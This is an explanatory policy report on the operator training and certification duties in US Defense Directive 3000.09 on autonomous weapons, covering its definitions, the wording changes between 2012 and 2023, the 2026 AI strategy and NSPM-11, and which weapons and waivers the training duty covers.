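# Operator training requirements in US Directive 3000.09 and in British, Australian and NATO policy on autonomous weapons

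## What Directive 3000.09 governs and the terms it uses

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs how the United States military designs, tests, buys and uses weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence from their operators. It requires the armed services to test these weapons, write the rules for using them, train their operators and certify that the operators have completed the training. The department reissued the directive in January 2023, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a further revision.

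A directive is an order from the department's leadership to the rest of the department. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the rulebook for such documents, says that a directive of this kind needs the approval of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary and applies across the whole department, from the services to the combatant commands. Because it is not a statute, the department can rewrite it on its own authority, although Congress has required the Secretary to tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It also doesn't bind the public, since rules that do so go into the Code of Federal Regulations. It therefore affects a company that builds armed drones only through the department, as the company's customer. The rulebook also excludes procedures from directives, so any training syllabus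 or pass mark would be in lower-level documents.

Since September 2025 the department has had two names, and directives issued under the old one remain in effect. The executive order *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025) allowed "Department of War" as a secondary title but left "Department of Defense" as the name in statute. The House voted in July 2026 to make the new name the legal one, as AP reported in *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026), but in late October the new name still rested on the executive order alone, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*.

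The Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012 and amended it in May 2017. It made the United States the first country with a formal policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The department's announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, attributes the update to changes in technology and in the department, and to the regular schedule for reissuing directives. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, judged that the new version revised the old one without radically changing it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*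 reports that the 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 set a 90-day deadline for the next update and ordered annual reviews after that.

British, Australian and NATO policies address the same problem. JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's policy on artificial intelligence, applies the test of "suitably qualified and experienced" personnel. Australia uses a series of legal, technical and command checks over a weapon's life, which it calls a system of control. NATO issues guidance to its members, which train their own forces.

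### Three kinds of weapon

The glossary of the 2023 text sorts weapons by who picks the target. The sophistication of the machine does not come into it.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The usual example is the decades-old Israeli Harpy drone, which attacks radars without anyone approving each one. According to CSIS, the Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours until it detects radar signals that match a library stored on board, then homes in on the transmitter and destroys it.

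A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. With a fire-and-forget missile, for example, the pilot chooses one aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself. The weapon may also find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones or time the shot, provided that an operator still decides which targets to attack.

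An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon system that picks targets and fires by itself, but whose operator can end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". For example, an air-defence battery guarding an airbase might have an automatic mode in which its computer launches interceptors at incoming rockets faster than anyone could approve each shot. The crew watches a display and can order the battery to hold fire.

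People outside the Defense Department more often use terms based on the word "loop". The Congressional Research Service matches "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "human on the loop" to supervised autonomous weapons and "human out of the loop" to fully autonomous weapons.

A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a "specific target group", but under the glossary a general class or type of target, such as any armoured vehicle, does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats that second point as uncertain. The article also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, the formation scatters before the swarm arrives, and the drones start searching for single tanks. The definition doesn't establish whether an operator selected those tanks,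 so the unit's own procedures would have to.

Whether some missiles count as semi-autonomous depends partly on the procedures their operators follow. A lock-on-after-launch missile is fired before its seeker finds a target. The Department of Defense classes it as semi-autonomous on the understanding that operators follow procedures which make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. A badly trained crew could fire the same missile and hit an unintended target.

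Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how a force chooses to use it. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which is semi-autonomous use.

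A newer dispute concerns software that takes in sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once. CSIS argues in its 2026 paper that such software can "select and engage" in the directive's sense, and that the definition should cover it explicitly. This would considerably affect training, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", and a staff officer at a targeting screen might then count as one.

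### Doctrine, TTPs, training and certification

The directive repeatedly names training, doctrine and TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures) together, but its glossary defines none of them. In ordinary military usage the three are different things, and the airbase battery is a convenient example of how they differ.

Doctrine is the set of official principles that guide how a force fights. For this battery, doctrine might permit automatic mode only during a mass rocket attack, and never while friendly aircraft are landing.

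Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) set out the specific actions a crew takes. For example, before the crew turns on automatic mode, one member calls the control tower to confirm that the runway approach is clear. Another marks on the screen the sector in which the system may fire. A third keeps a hand near the hold-fire control until the attack is over, and then takes the battery out of automatic mode.

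Training prepares the crew to do all this when they are tired, at night and with sirens sounding. They practise on a simulator, including runs in which the tower doesn't answer or the system starts tracking something it shouldn't.

Certification is the record. The service formally states that its operators have completed the training to the required standard.

Any of these can be sound while another is missing. A crew may be skilled in a procedure that headquarters withdrew last year. Doctrine may forbid automatic mode near friendly aircraft while no TTP covers how the crew should check for them. A crew may still hold a certificate after losing the skill it records, especially if they have not used automatic mode since the course.

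The 2023 text uses "certification" in more than one sense. Paragraph 2.3.a concerns safety certification of the weapons, and paragraph 2.3.f concerns certification of the staff who test them. Neither is evidence that an operator can use the weapon. Paragraph 2.9.b.(7) makes certifying operators a duty of the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies.

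### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon can go ahead if it passes the senior review, in which top officials approve it before formal development and again before fielding (placing it into operational use). Some mainly defensive types are exempt from this review. Neither the 2023 text nor the earlier policy requires a human to approve every shot, but many people believe that Pentagon policy does, and some senior officers have believed it too. CSIS gave examples in 2022. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, had said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, drew a similar line for lethal force against people, and a news outlet reported it as official policy.

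Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, while the Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. These positions are compatible because the directive contains no general ban or general permission, and officials decide on each system. The department has not said publicly whether it has fielded any such weapons.

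Paragraph 1.2.a requires a design that allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define the phrase, and the vagueness is deliberate. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, between kinds of warfare and between functions of one weapon. It adds that judgment here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control.

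The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes United Nations talks where several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" while US representatives kept to their own formula. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulas in use among Australia's coalition partners.

A standard this loose depends heavily on training, as the airbase crew shows. When a crew member approves each interceptor, there is a human decision to examine for every shot. In automatic mode, the crew makes its main decisions beforehand: whether to switch the system on, over which sector and for how long. After that, it can only watch and stop the system. Those decisions are worth something only if the crew can predict what the battery will do. Operators need to know whether it can distinguish a rocket from a returning friendly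 drone, how it responds to a decoy, and how many seconds pass between a warning on the display and a launch. Without that knowledge, they can press a button but exercise little judgment. An inspector therefore cannot test compliance by counting human approvals, because there may be none, and has to ask what the operators understood when they switched the system on.

Paragraph 1.2.a.(3) requires controls to be "readily understandable to trained operators", which lets designers assume training that somebody else has to provide. The glossary lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of "failure", along with jamming and coding mistakes. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, and specifies that this does not mean never firing. A course that taught the airbase crew only to distrust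 automatic mode would therefore neglect the need to complete the mission.

Training can't prevent every mistake. If rockets arrive faster than a person can react, even an excellent crew may only be able to stop a mistake from being repeated. The directive therefore also relies on the weapon's design. Paragraph 1.2.a.(1) requires testing and other measures to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will stay within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended, and that if it can't, it will end the engagement or return to the operator for more input.

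### Why learned software makes this harder

None of the definitions depends on machine learning. The Harpy drone, for example, does not use it. An instructor can teach the Harpy's targeting rule in one sentence: it attacks transmitters that match its library. An operator who knows what is in the library knows a good deal about what the drone will attack.

A machine-learning system has no such rule for an instructor to teach. Developers run a learning algorithm over a large set of examples, and the resulting model does the recognising. The instructor instead has test results, which show how many drones of a given type the model picked out at particular ranges and in particular weather. Operators need to know that any prediction of how the model will behave in untested conditions, such as a dust storm, is an inference.

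CSIS pointed out in its 2022 commentary that when battlefield conditions change, developers have to retrain the model on new data or accept that it may perform worse. Suppose the airbase crew has noticed over several months that the battery ignores slow, low-flying drones, which are the kind its own side uses. Overnight, developers install an update so that the battery will recognise a new enemy drone that also flies low and slowly. The crew's unwritten rule of thumb may now be wrong, even though their training was sound when they had it and their certificates have not expired.

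Directive 3000.09 covers software changes more fully than the retraining of operators after them. For weapons that go through senior review, paragraph 4.1.d.(3) requires proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Section 3 requires testing of later changes to confirm that critical safety features still work and to find any new operating states. No paragraph requires operators to be retrained after a software change. The closest provision, paragraph 2.9.b.(8), requires training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures to be reviewed "periodically". A service could comply with one review a year even if its software changed every month.

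## The training clauses and their wording from 2012 to 2026

The periodic review in paragraph 2.9.b.(8) is one of more than a dozen provisions on training in the 2023 text, which was still the latest known version of Directive 3000.09 on 6 December 2026. The provisions are spread across the opening policy statement, the list of officials' responsibilities and the checklist for senior review, with no separate chapter on training, so a reader has to assemble them to find out who must do what.

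### Who owes what

In the table, "the services" means everyone with duties under paragraph 2.9: the secretaries of the military departments, the head of Special Operations Command, and the directors of defence agencies and field activities. "The reviewers" are the officials who approve a weapon for fielding: the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

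| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a.(1) | Nobody named | Establish training, doctrine and TTPs for the particular system |
| 1.2.a.(3) | Nobody named, but 2.9.b.(6) gives the task to the services | Build controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear steps for turning functions on and off |
| 2.4 | Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness | Set and oversee policy for training individuals, units and staffs |
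| 2.9.a.(1) | The services | Develop and implement training, doctrine and TTPs as part of creating a weapon that allows human judgment |
| 2.9.b.(7) | The services | Certify that operators have had training in the system's capabilities, doctrine and TTPs |
| 2.9.b.(8) | The services | Establish training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do |
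| 2.10.a | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Develop and implement joint training, doctrine and TTPs |
| 2.12.a | Combatant commanders | Use each weapon in a manner consistent with its operators' training |
| 4.1.d.(1) | The reviewers | Verify that a demonstration has shown that training, doctrine, TTPs and controls allow human judgment and lawful use |
| 4.1.d.(4) | The reviewers | Verify that adequate training exists, that someone reviews it periodically, and that operators and commanders use it |
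| 4.1.d.(5) | The reviewers | Verify that trained operators can readily understand the controls |

Paragraph 1.2.a.(1) states that training "will be established" but does not say by whom. Section 2 of the directive assigns the responsibilities. The Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness writes the policy for training programmes, under a separate directive on military training (number 1322.18). The services build and run the courses and certify the operators. The Chairman handles joint training, which matters when crews from different services work together. In the airbase example, an Army battery may be guarding an Air Force runway, so the control tower also has to know the battery's hold-fire procedure.

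The services supply trained crews to combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or for a function such as transport. Paragraph 2.12.a requires these commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with the operators' training. Suppose the battery's crew has trained on automatic mode only against rockets. A commander who orders the crew to use that mode against slow drones has gone beyond that training, even if the battery can shoot them down. Leaving a scenario out of the course therefore narrows what a commander may later do.

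Paragraph 2.12.a lists "certification" as well as "operator training". Because "certification" comes straight after "testing", it may refer to the weapon's safety certification rather than the crew's certificates. No paragraph explicitly bars an uncertified operator from using the weapon. Readers must infer this ban from the services' duty to certify and the commander's duty to stay within the training.

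Paragraph 1.2.f sets a further requirement for weapons that use AI. It applies the AI ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020, one of which calls for "relevant personnel" to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers produced it and how to operate it. "Relevant personnel" is a wider term than "operators" and could include the people who maintain the weapon or the staff officers who plan its missions.

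### What the wording leaves open

None of these paragraphs specifies training hours, a pass mark or how often a certificate must be renewed. The directive requires training to be "adequate" and to be reviewed "periodically", but its glossary defines neither word. One service could run a two-day course and another a two-month course on the same weapon, and an inspector relying only on the directive would struggle to fault either.

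The directive gives engineers firmer standards than it gives those who train operators. It refers engineers to Military Standard 882E for system safety and to Instruction 8500.01 for cybersecurity. Under paragraph 2.3.b, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, and paragraph 2.3.c calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. The only comparable reference for training is in paragraph 2.4, which cites the general directive on military training.

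The directive doesn't set a training interval, and it doesn't order each service to set one in writing for each weapon. The first omission is reasonable, because the same clauses cover a homing missile and a drone swarm, and no single number of hours would suit both. The department's rulebook also keeps procedures out of directives. These reasons don't explain why the directive leaves out the order to the services.

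The services' two main duties also differ. Under paragraph 2.9.b.(7) they certify that operators "have been trained" in the system's capabilities, doctrine and TTPs. A record of attendance might satisfy the literal wording, although the clause also gives the purpose of the training, which is to exercise human judgment and use the weapon lawfully and with care. Under paragraph 2.9.b.(8) the services must "ensure operators and commanders understand" how the autonomy works and where its limits lie, including when an enemy interferes with it. Attendance does not prove understanding, so a service that wants to show it has met both duties will need to assess people in some way, even though the directive does not require a test.

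Paragraph 2.9.b.(8) entitles commanders to training that makes them understand the weapon, and the reviewers must verify that commanders use such training, but the certification duty mentions only operators. At the airbase, the crew member at the console needs a certificate, but the officer who decides whether to switch on automatic mode, over which sector and for how long, may not need one. This is probably the most serious gap in the wording, because those decisions involve most of the human judgment once the battery is firing by itself. A service can still certify its commanders.

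#### When reviewers first ask about training

For weapons that need senior review, officials go through one checklist before formal development and another before fielding. Exempt weapons skip both checklists, and a waiver can lift them, but the services' own duties under paragraph 2.9 apply in either case. The fielding checklist, paragraph 4.1.d, has seven items, three of which concern training or trained operators. The development checklist, paragraph 4.1.c, also has seven items. It requires plans for testing, plans for following the AI ethical principles, and a preliminary legal review, but does not mention training.

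Two items on the development checklist come close to requiring reviewers to ask what the operators will know. Reviewers must verify that the design allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", and that the design and the concept of employment together account for risks to people and things that are not targets. A careful reviewer could hardly judge either point without asking about the operators' knowledge, but the checklist doesn't require it.

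Formal development of a major weapon starts at Milestone B, the decision to commit to engineering the product. Contractors have normally built the displays and controls by the time of the fielding review. If trials of the airbase battery then showed that a crew needs 20 seconds to notice that the system is tracking a friendly drone, but the display allows only eight, more instruction might save a second or two. The crew would still need a different display, which is expensive to build at that stage. A programme office would do well to bring a training plan to the development review anyway, particularly as paragraph 2.9.a.(1) already makes training part of designing and developing the weapon.

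Paragraph 4.1.d.(4) also has a timing problem, because reviewers must verify before fielding that operators and commanders have "used" the training and that someone has "periodically reviewed" it. A new weapon has no operational users before it is fielded, so the evidence can only come from trial crews and exercises. For a new course, the "periodic" review may be no more than a schedule.

The 2023 text created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which provides staff support to the reviewers. Its members represent the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and operational-testing offices, along with the Joint Staff's directorates for strategy, communications and force structure and the Chairman's legal counsel. The Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, who sets training policy, and the Joint Staff's J7 directorate, which handles joint training and doctrine, are not represented.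 The group may consult them, but it need not include a training specialist when it examines a weapon.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Most of this wording predates 2023. Paragraph 4.1.d.(4), which uses "adequate" and "periodically" without defining them, is word for word the same as in the version that the Department of Defense issued in November 2012. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official whose office handled the 2023 reissue, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A second Breaking Defense article reported that the document had grown from 15 pages to 24 but contained no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

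The table lists the differences in the clauses on operator training, except for changed prepositions and updated job titles. "Encl." means an enclosure at the back of the 2012 text.

| Paragraph in 2023 | Paragraph in 2012 | Words in 2012 | Words in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a.(1) | 4.a.(1) | No equivalent | "applicable to the system in question" |
| 1.2.a.(1) | 4.a.(1) | "ensure" | "provide sufficient confidence" |
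| 1.2.a.(3)(a) | 4.a.(3)(a) | No equivalent | "clearly indicating what actions operators need to perform" |
| 1.2.a.(3)(b) | 4.a.(3)(b) | "traceable feedback" | "transparent feedback" |
| 2.4 | Encl. 4, 3 | "provide policy" | "establishes policy" |
| 2.9.b.(7) | Encl. 4, 8.a.(5) | "applicable ROE" | "ROE that are applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable" |
| 2.10.a | None | No equivalent | The Chairman's duty to develop and implement joint training |
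| 4.1.d | Encl. 3, 1.b | "shall ensure" | "will verify" |
| 4.1.d.(1) | Encl. 3, 1.b.(1) | "have demonstrated the capability" | "have been demonstrated" |

The change to the certification clause has the most practical effect on a course. Rules of engagement (ROE) are the orders on when and against whom a force may use its weapons. Commanders usually issue them for a particular operation, so a crew training in peacetime does not yet have the rules under which it will fight. On a strict reading, the 2012 clause required training only in the rules that applied. The 2023 clause also requires training in rules that the service can reasonably expect. For example, if a wartime rule is likely to forbid automatic mode whenever civilian flights are using the runway, the airbase crew's instructor now has to cover it.

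In 2012 the department said that testing, training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures would together "ensure" that weapons worked as intended. The newer promise of "sufficient confidence" is weaker but more realistic, because no course can guarantee how a crew or a machine will behave under attack. The words "applicable to the system in question", added to the same paragraph, mean that one generic course on autonomy is not enough for every weapon.

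The 2023 text gives the Chairman a new duty to develop and implement joint training. The 2012 text required the Chairman to publish joint doctrine "as appropriate" but assigned the Chairman no training task. The 2023 text keeps "as appropriate" for publishing joint doctrine but does not apply it to the training duty. Paragraph 2.3.f, on curricula and certification for the staff who test these weapons, is also new, but it does not cover operators.

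The department also moved the services' general duty to provide training. In 2012 it was one item in a long list of things to develop, next to logistics support and protection against tampering. In the 2023 wording, paragraph 2.9.a opens with the duty to create weapons that allow appropriate human judgment and presents training as part of fulfilling it. Under that wording, a service that neglects training also falls short of its duty on human judgment, which makes the failure more serious than it was under the 2012 text.

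The change from "shall ensure" to "will verify" might suggest that senior reviewers now check the services' work instead of being responsible for the result. It may also only reflect drafting style, because the 2023 text drops "shall" throughout.

The directive was amended in May 2017, between the two versions, and some of this wording could have changed then. A substantive change seems unlikely, because the 2023 text identifies the directive it replaces by its original 2012 date, and Breaking Defense described the reissue as an update to "decade-old guidance".

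### The January 2026 AI strategy

Every training clause serves the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which some critics in early 2026 believed the Pentagon had dropped. They were responding to the Secretary's memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force, and the Secretary wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) stated that the memo "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement for operators of autonomous weapons.

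The text of the memo does not support Human Rights Watch's claim. The memo does not contain the phrase "human judgment", mention Directive 3000.09 or cancel any directive. Leaving a requirement out of a strategy does not repeal it. The memo's classified annex could contain more, but the claim concerned the memo itself.

Later evidence also suggests that the directive remained in force. After the memo, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* still described the directive as the approval process for such weapons. In June 2026 a Defense Department official cited it as current policy in a statement to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That overstates what the directive requires, but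 an official would be unlikely to cite a policy that the department had abandoned.

Human Rights Watch had better grounds for worrying about the memo's direction. The memo sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, and the memo does not exempt it. On its face, the memo could therefore allow the board to waive an operator-training requirement, although under the directive only the Deputy Secretary can waive senior review. The memo also lists "test and evaluation and certification" as a possible obstacle to rapid fielding. "Certification" here probably refers to equipment, but the memo does not define it. The memo also requires the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy, which could affect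 the responsible-AI documents that paragraph 1.2.f relies on.

The memo does not require operator training, and its section on talent is about hiring. But it makes the training clauses harder to satisfy because it calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. A crew could complete a course on software that uses one model and be working with another by the following month, possibly before anyone has reviewed the course. For now this is more of a concern for planning and targeting tools than for the weapons themselves. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon system.

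The strategy also orders the services and combatant commands to build AI and autonomy into the development of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), and to appoint a senior person to lead that work. Paragraph 2.9.b.(7) requires certified operators to know the TTPs for their system. If the services revise the TTPs more often, certificates will go out of date sooner.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue rewrite

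The 90-day deadline for updating the directive comes from section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. The same clause requires the annual reviews "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The 2012 text gave the department five years to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current.

Section 3(a) contains no instruction about training and no mention of human judgment. The update must ensure that the department adopts AI systems which "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and it must follow the general policy in section 2. That policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official could regard a long certification course as such a barrier. But it also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and it keeps commanders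 accountable for meeting their obligations on lawful use and civil liberties. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and where that ability depends on an operator, the operator needs training.

Section 5(c) does cover training. It orders the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to create an "AI for National Security Curriculum" within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The curriculum is supposed to teach relevant staff to use AI systems in line with official guidance and keep them informed about what current AI can and cannot do. Because this is general education across the military and the intelligence agencies, it can't replace the system-specific training in paragraph 1.2.a.(1). Someone who has completed the curriculum may know why a vision model fails in fog, but would not know how many seconds the airbase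 battery allows for a hold-fire order.

The short deadline drew an objection from Congress within a week. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June. He asked how the department would limit the harm from a revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement". He put six numbered questions and asked for answers by 26 June. They concern:

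- friendly fire
- whether adversaries might exploit accidents to get US forces expelled from allied territory
- how the department is balancing speed against enemy manipulation of the weapons
- protection of civilians in host countries
- what the department has told its allies
- staff for preventing and responding to civilian harm

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) first made Gallego's letter public. Gallego did not ask how the department will train or certify operators, although a full answer on friendly fire would have to cover that. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had not yet had a reply.

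Horowitz, who led the 2023 reissue and has since left government, told NOTUS that his team had drafted the current version to adapt to new technology. He said he was not especially worried about an update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Reliability may not be enough, since a crew can misunderstand a battery that works exactly as designed. The training clauses exist to prevent such misunderstandings.

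The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. Just Security still treated the update as pending on 24 July, and news and web searches on 6 December 2026 found no revised directive. The searches did not cover the department's issuances website, where a new version would normally appear, and the department could have issued one without publishing it. Anyone who has to comply should check that site for a version dated after 25 January 2023 before relying on these paragraph numbers.

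The services must still meet the training and certification requirements in the 2023 text until a replacement takes effect, and missing the deadline does not in itself change that. NSPM-11 orders an update but does not suspend or cancel the existing directive. The only document it names for repeal is National Security Memorandum 25, an earlier order on AI. Outsiders cannot sue to force the department to publish the update, because NSPM-11 includes the usual clause that it creates no enforceable rights.

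A reorganisation that began in the autumn gives the department another reason to revisit that wording. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a planning memo of 30 November that does not appear to deal with Directive 3000.09. The memo set deadlines of 4 December for giving the services direction on robotics career fields and ratings (job specialties), and 1 October 2027 for the command to reach initial operational capability.

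The 2023 text would no longer fit if the command had the "service-like authorities" that Hegseth wants for it. Special Operations Command is the only combatant command named in paragraph 2.9, so its head must certify operators, as a service secretary must. Other combatant commanders have only the duties in paragraph 2.12, which include respecting the operators' training but not providing or certifying it. If the new command starts to train its own drone crews, the department will have to add its commander to paragraph 2.9 or leave certification to the services that supplied the crews.

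## Which weapons and which people the training duty covers

Whichever headquarters trains the crews, the certification duty in paragraph 2.9.b.(7) covers every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon within the directive's scope, including those that never go to senior review. Four questions establish whether the duty applies to a system and how strictly:

1. Is the system a weapon that the directive covers?
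2. Is it autonomous, semi-autonomous or capable of both?
3. Does paragraph 1.2.d exempt it from senior review?
4. Is the force fielding it or only testing it?

The training duty applies to all systems within the directive's scope, and only to those. The type of weapon and the exemptions mostly affect who else checks the training, and fielding affects when the training has to be ready.

The Pentagon has published little about how the directive classifies particular weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss how specific systems fare under the review. Anyone classifying a weapon must therefore rely mainly on the directive's wording, with some help from former officials.

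### What falls outside the directive

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, and it includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes:

- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that the operator steers, for example by wire or laser
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

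Crews still need training on many of these, but the duty to provide it comes from other rules.

In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, gives an unarmed surveillance drone as an example of an excluded platform. A unit could fly such a drone for years without certifying anyone under the directive. If the unit then arms it with a guided missile, the training duty begins, even though the crew may feel they already know the aircraft. Human Rights Watch mentions a criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them for surveillance.

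The directive also applies only to the Department of Defense. As Human Rights Watch points out, it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

### Exempt weapons still need certified operators

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that the force does not intend to use autonomously in any mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets
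- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, and select only equipment as targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The airbase battery qualifies because it defends a staffed installation against rockets. The directive calls equipment "materiel", and Scharre's examples of materiel include aircraft and vehicles, so the equipment can apparently have people in it.

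The 2023 text widened these exemptions. Under the 2012 text, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as the people it defended, and Scharre notes that this let them shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The battery's operators can now work from elsewhere over a network. They then depend on a data link to stop the battery, so their course needs to cover what it does when the link fails.

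The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles is new, and Scharre observes that it lacks the restriction to sudden or massed attacks. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption had made an armed version of the robot dog Spot easier to develop.

None of these exemptions removes the certification duty, because paragraph 2.9.b applies to "the systems in Paragraph 2.9.a", which are autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in general, including exempt ones. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, similarly reads the testing rules as applying to all such weapons, with senior review added for some. He does not discuss certification, so applying his reasoning to it is an interpretation, but nothing in the text contradicts it.

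The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes senior review as a requirement for "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". This seems too broad, because paragraph 1.2.d.(1) of the directive exempts weapons that are only semi-autonomous. Whether those weapons need senior review affects who checks the training, but the service has to certify operators either way.

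In practice, certification may be the only check most weapons get. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required senior review of any weapon. If so, for more than six years no senior reviewer had used the directive's fielding checklist to examine the operator training for any weapon.

Human Rights Watch also complains that the directive does not make clear who decides whether a weapon needs review. Paragraph 2.2.b partly addresses this by telling the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to ensure that acquisition rules require a written record of any exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to tick. The working group can advise a service that asks, but the paragraph does not specify who records the exemption.

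That record helps anyone inspecting the training, because it should describe the weapon's intended use. If it describes the airbase battery as a defence against incoming rockets, but the course also teaches crews to destroy supply trucks on a distant road in automatic mode, then either the course or the exemption is wrong. Under paragraph 2.12.c, combatant commanders must not allow the use of an exempt weapon outside its exemption without senior approval, so they need to know the exemption's limits as well as the crew does.

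### The waiver for urgent military need

Paragraph 4.2 allows any of four senior officials to ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver can cover "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c", meaning all of Section 4 and the paragraph that requires senior review. On the wording alone, it does not cover the certification duty (Section 2), the general requirement to establish training (paragraph 1.2.a) or the testing rules (Section 3).

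This is an interpretation of the text, not an official ruling. The Congressional Research Service and Human Rights Watch both describe the waiver as lifting senior review, and neither addresses certification.

A waiver would still weaken the safeguards on training, because the service would certify its own crews, probably in a hurry, and the senior reviewers would not check the result.

The 2026 defence act, as reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or its successor. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and estimate how long the waiver will last, but it need not mention training. The requirement might not cover waivers from the Barrier Removal Board, because the law refers to waivers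 "under" the directive and the board's power comes from the January 2026 AI strategy.

### Testing and fielding

The Department of Defense defines fielding by how a force uses a weapon, regardless of how the force bought it. A weapon that a unit takes on a combat patrol counts as fielded, even if the programme office still calls it a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

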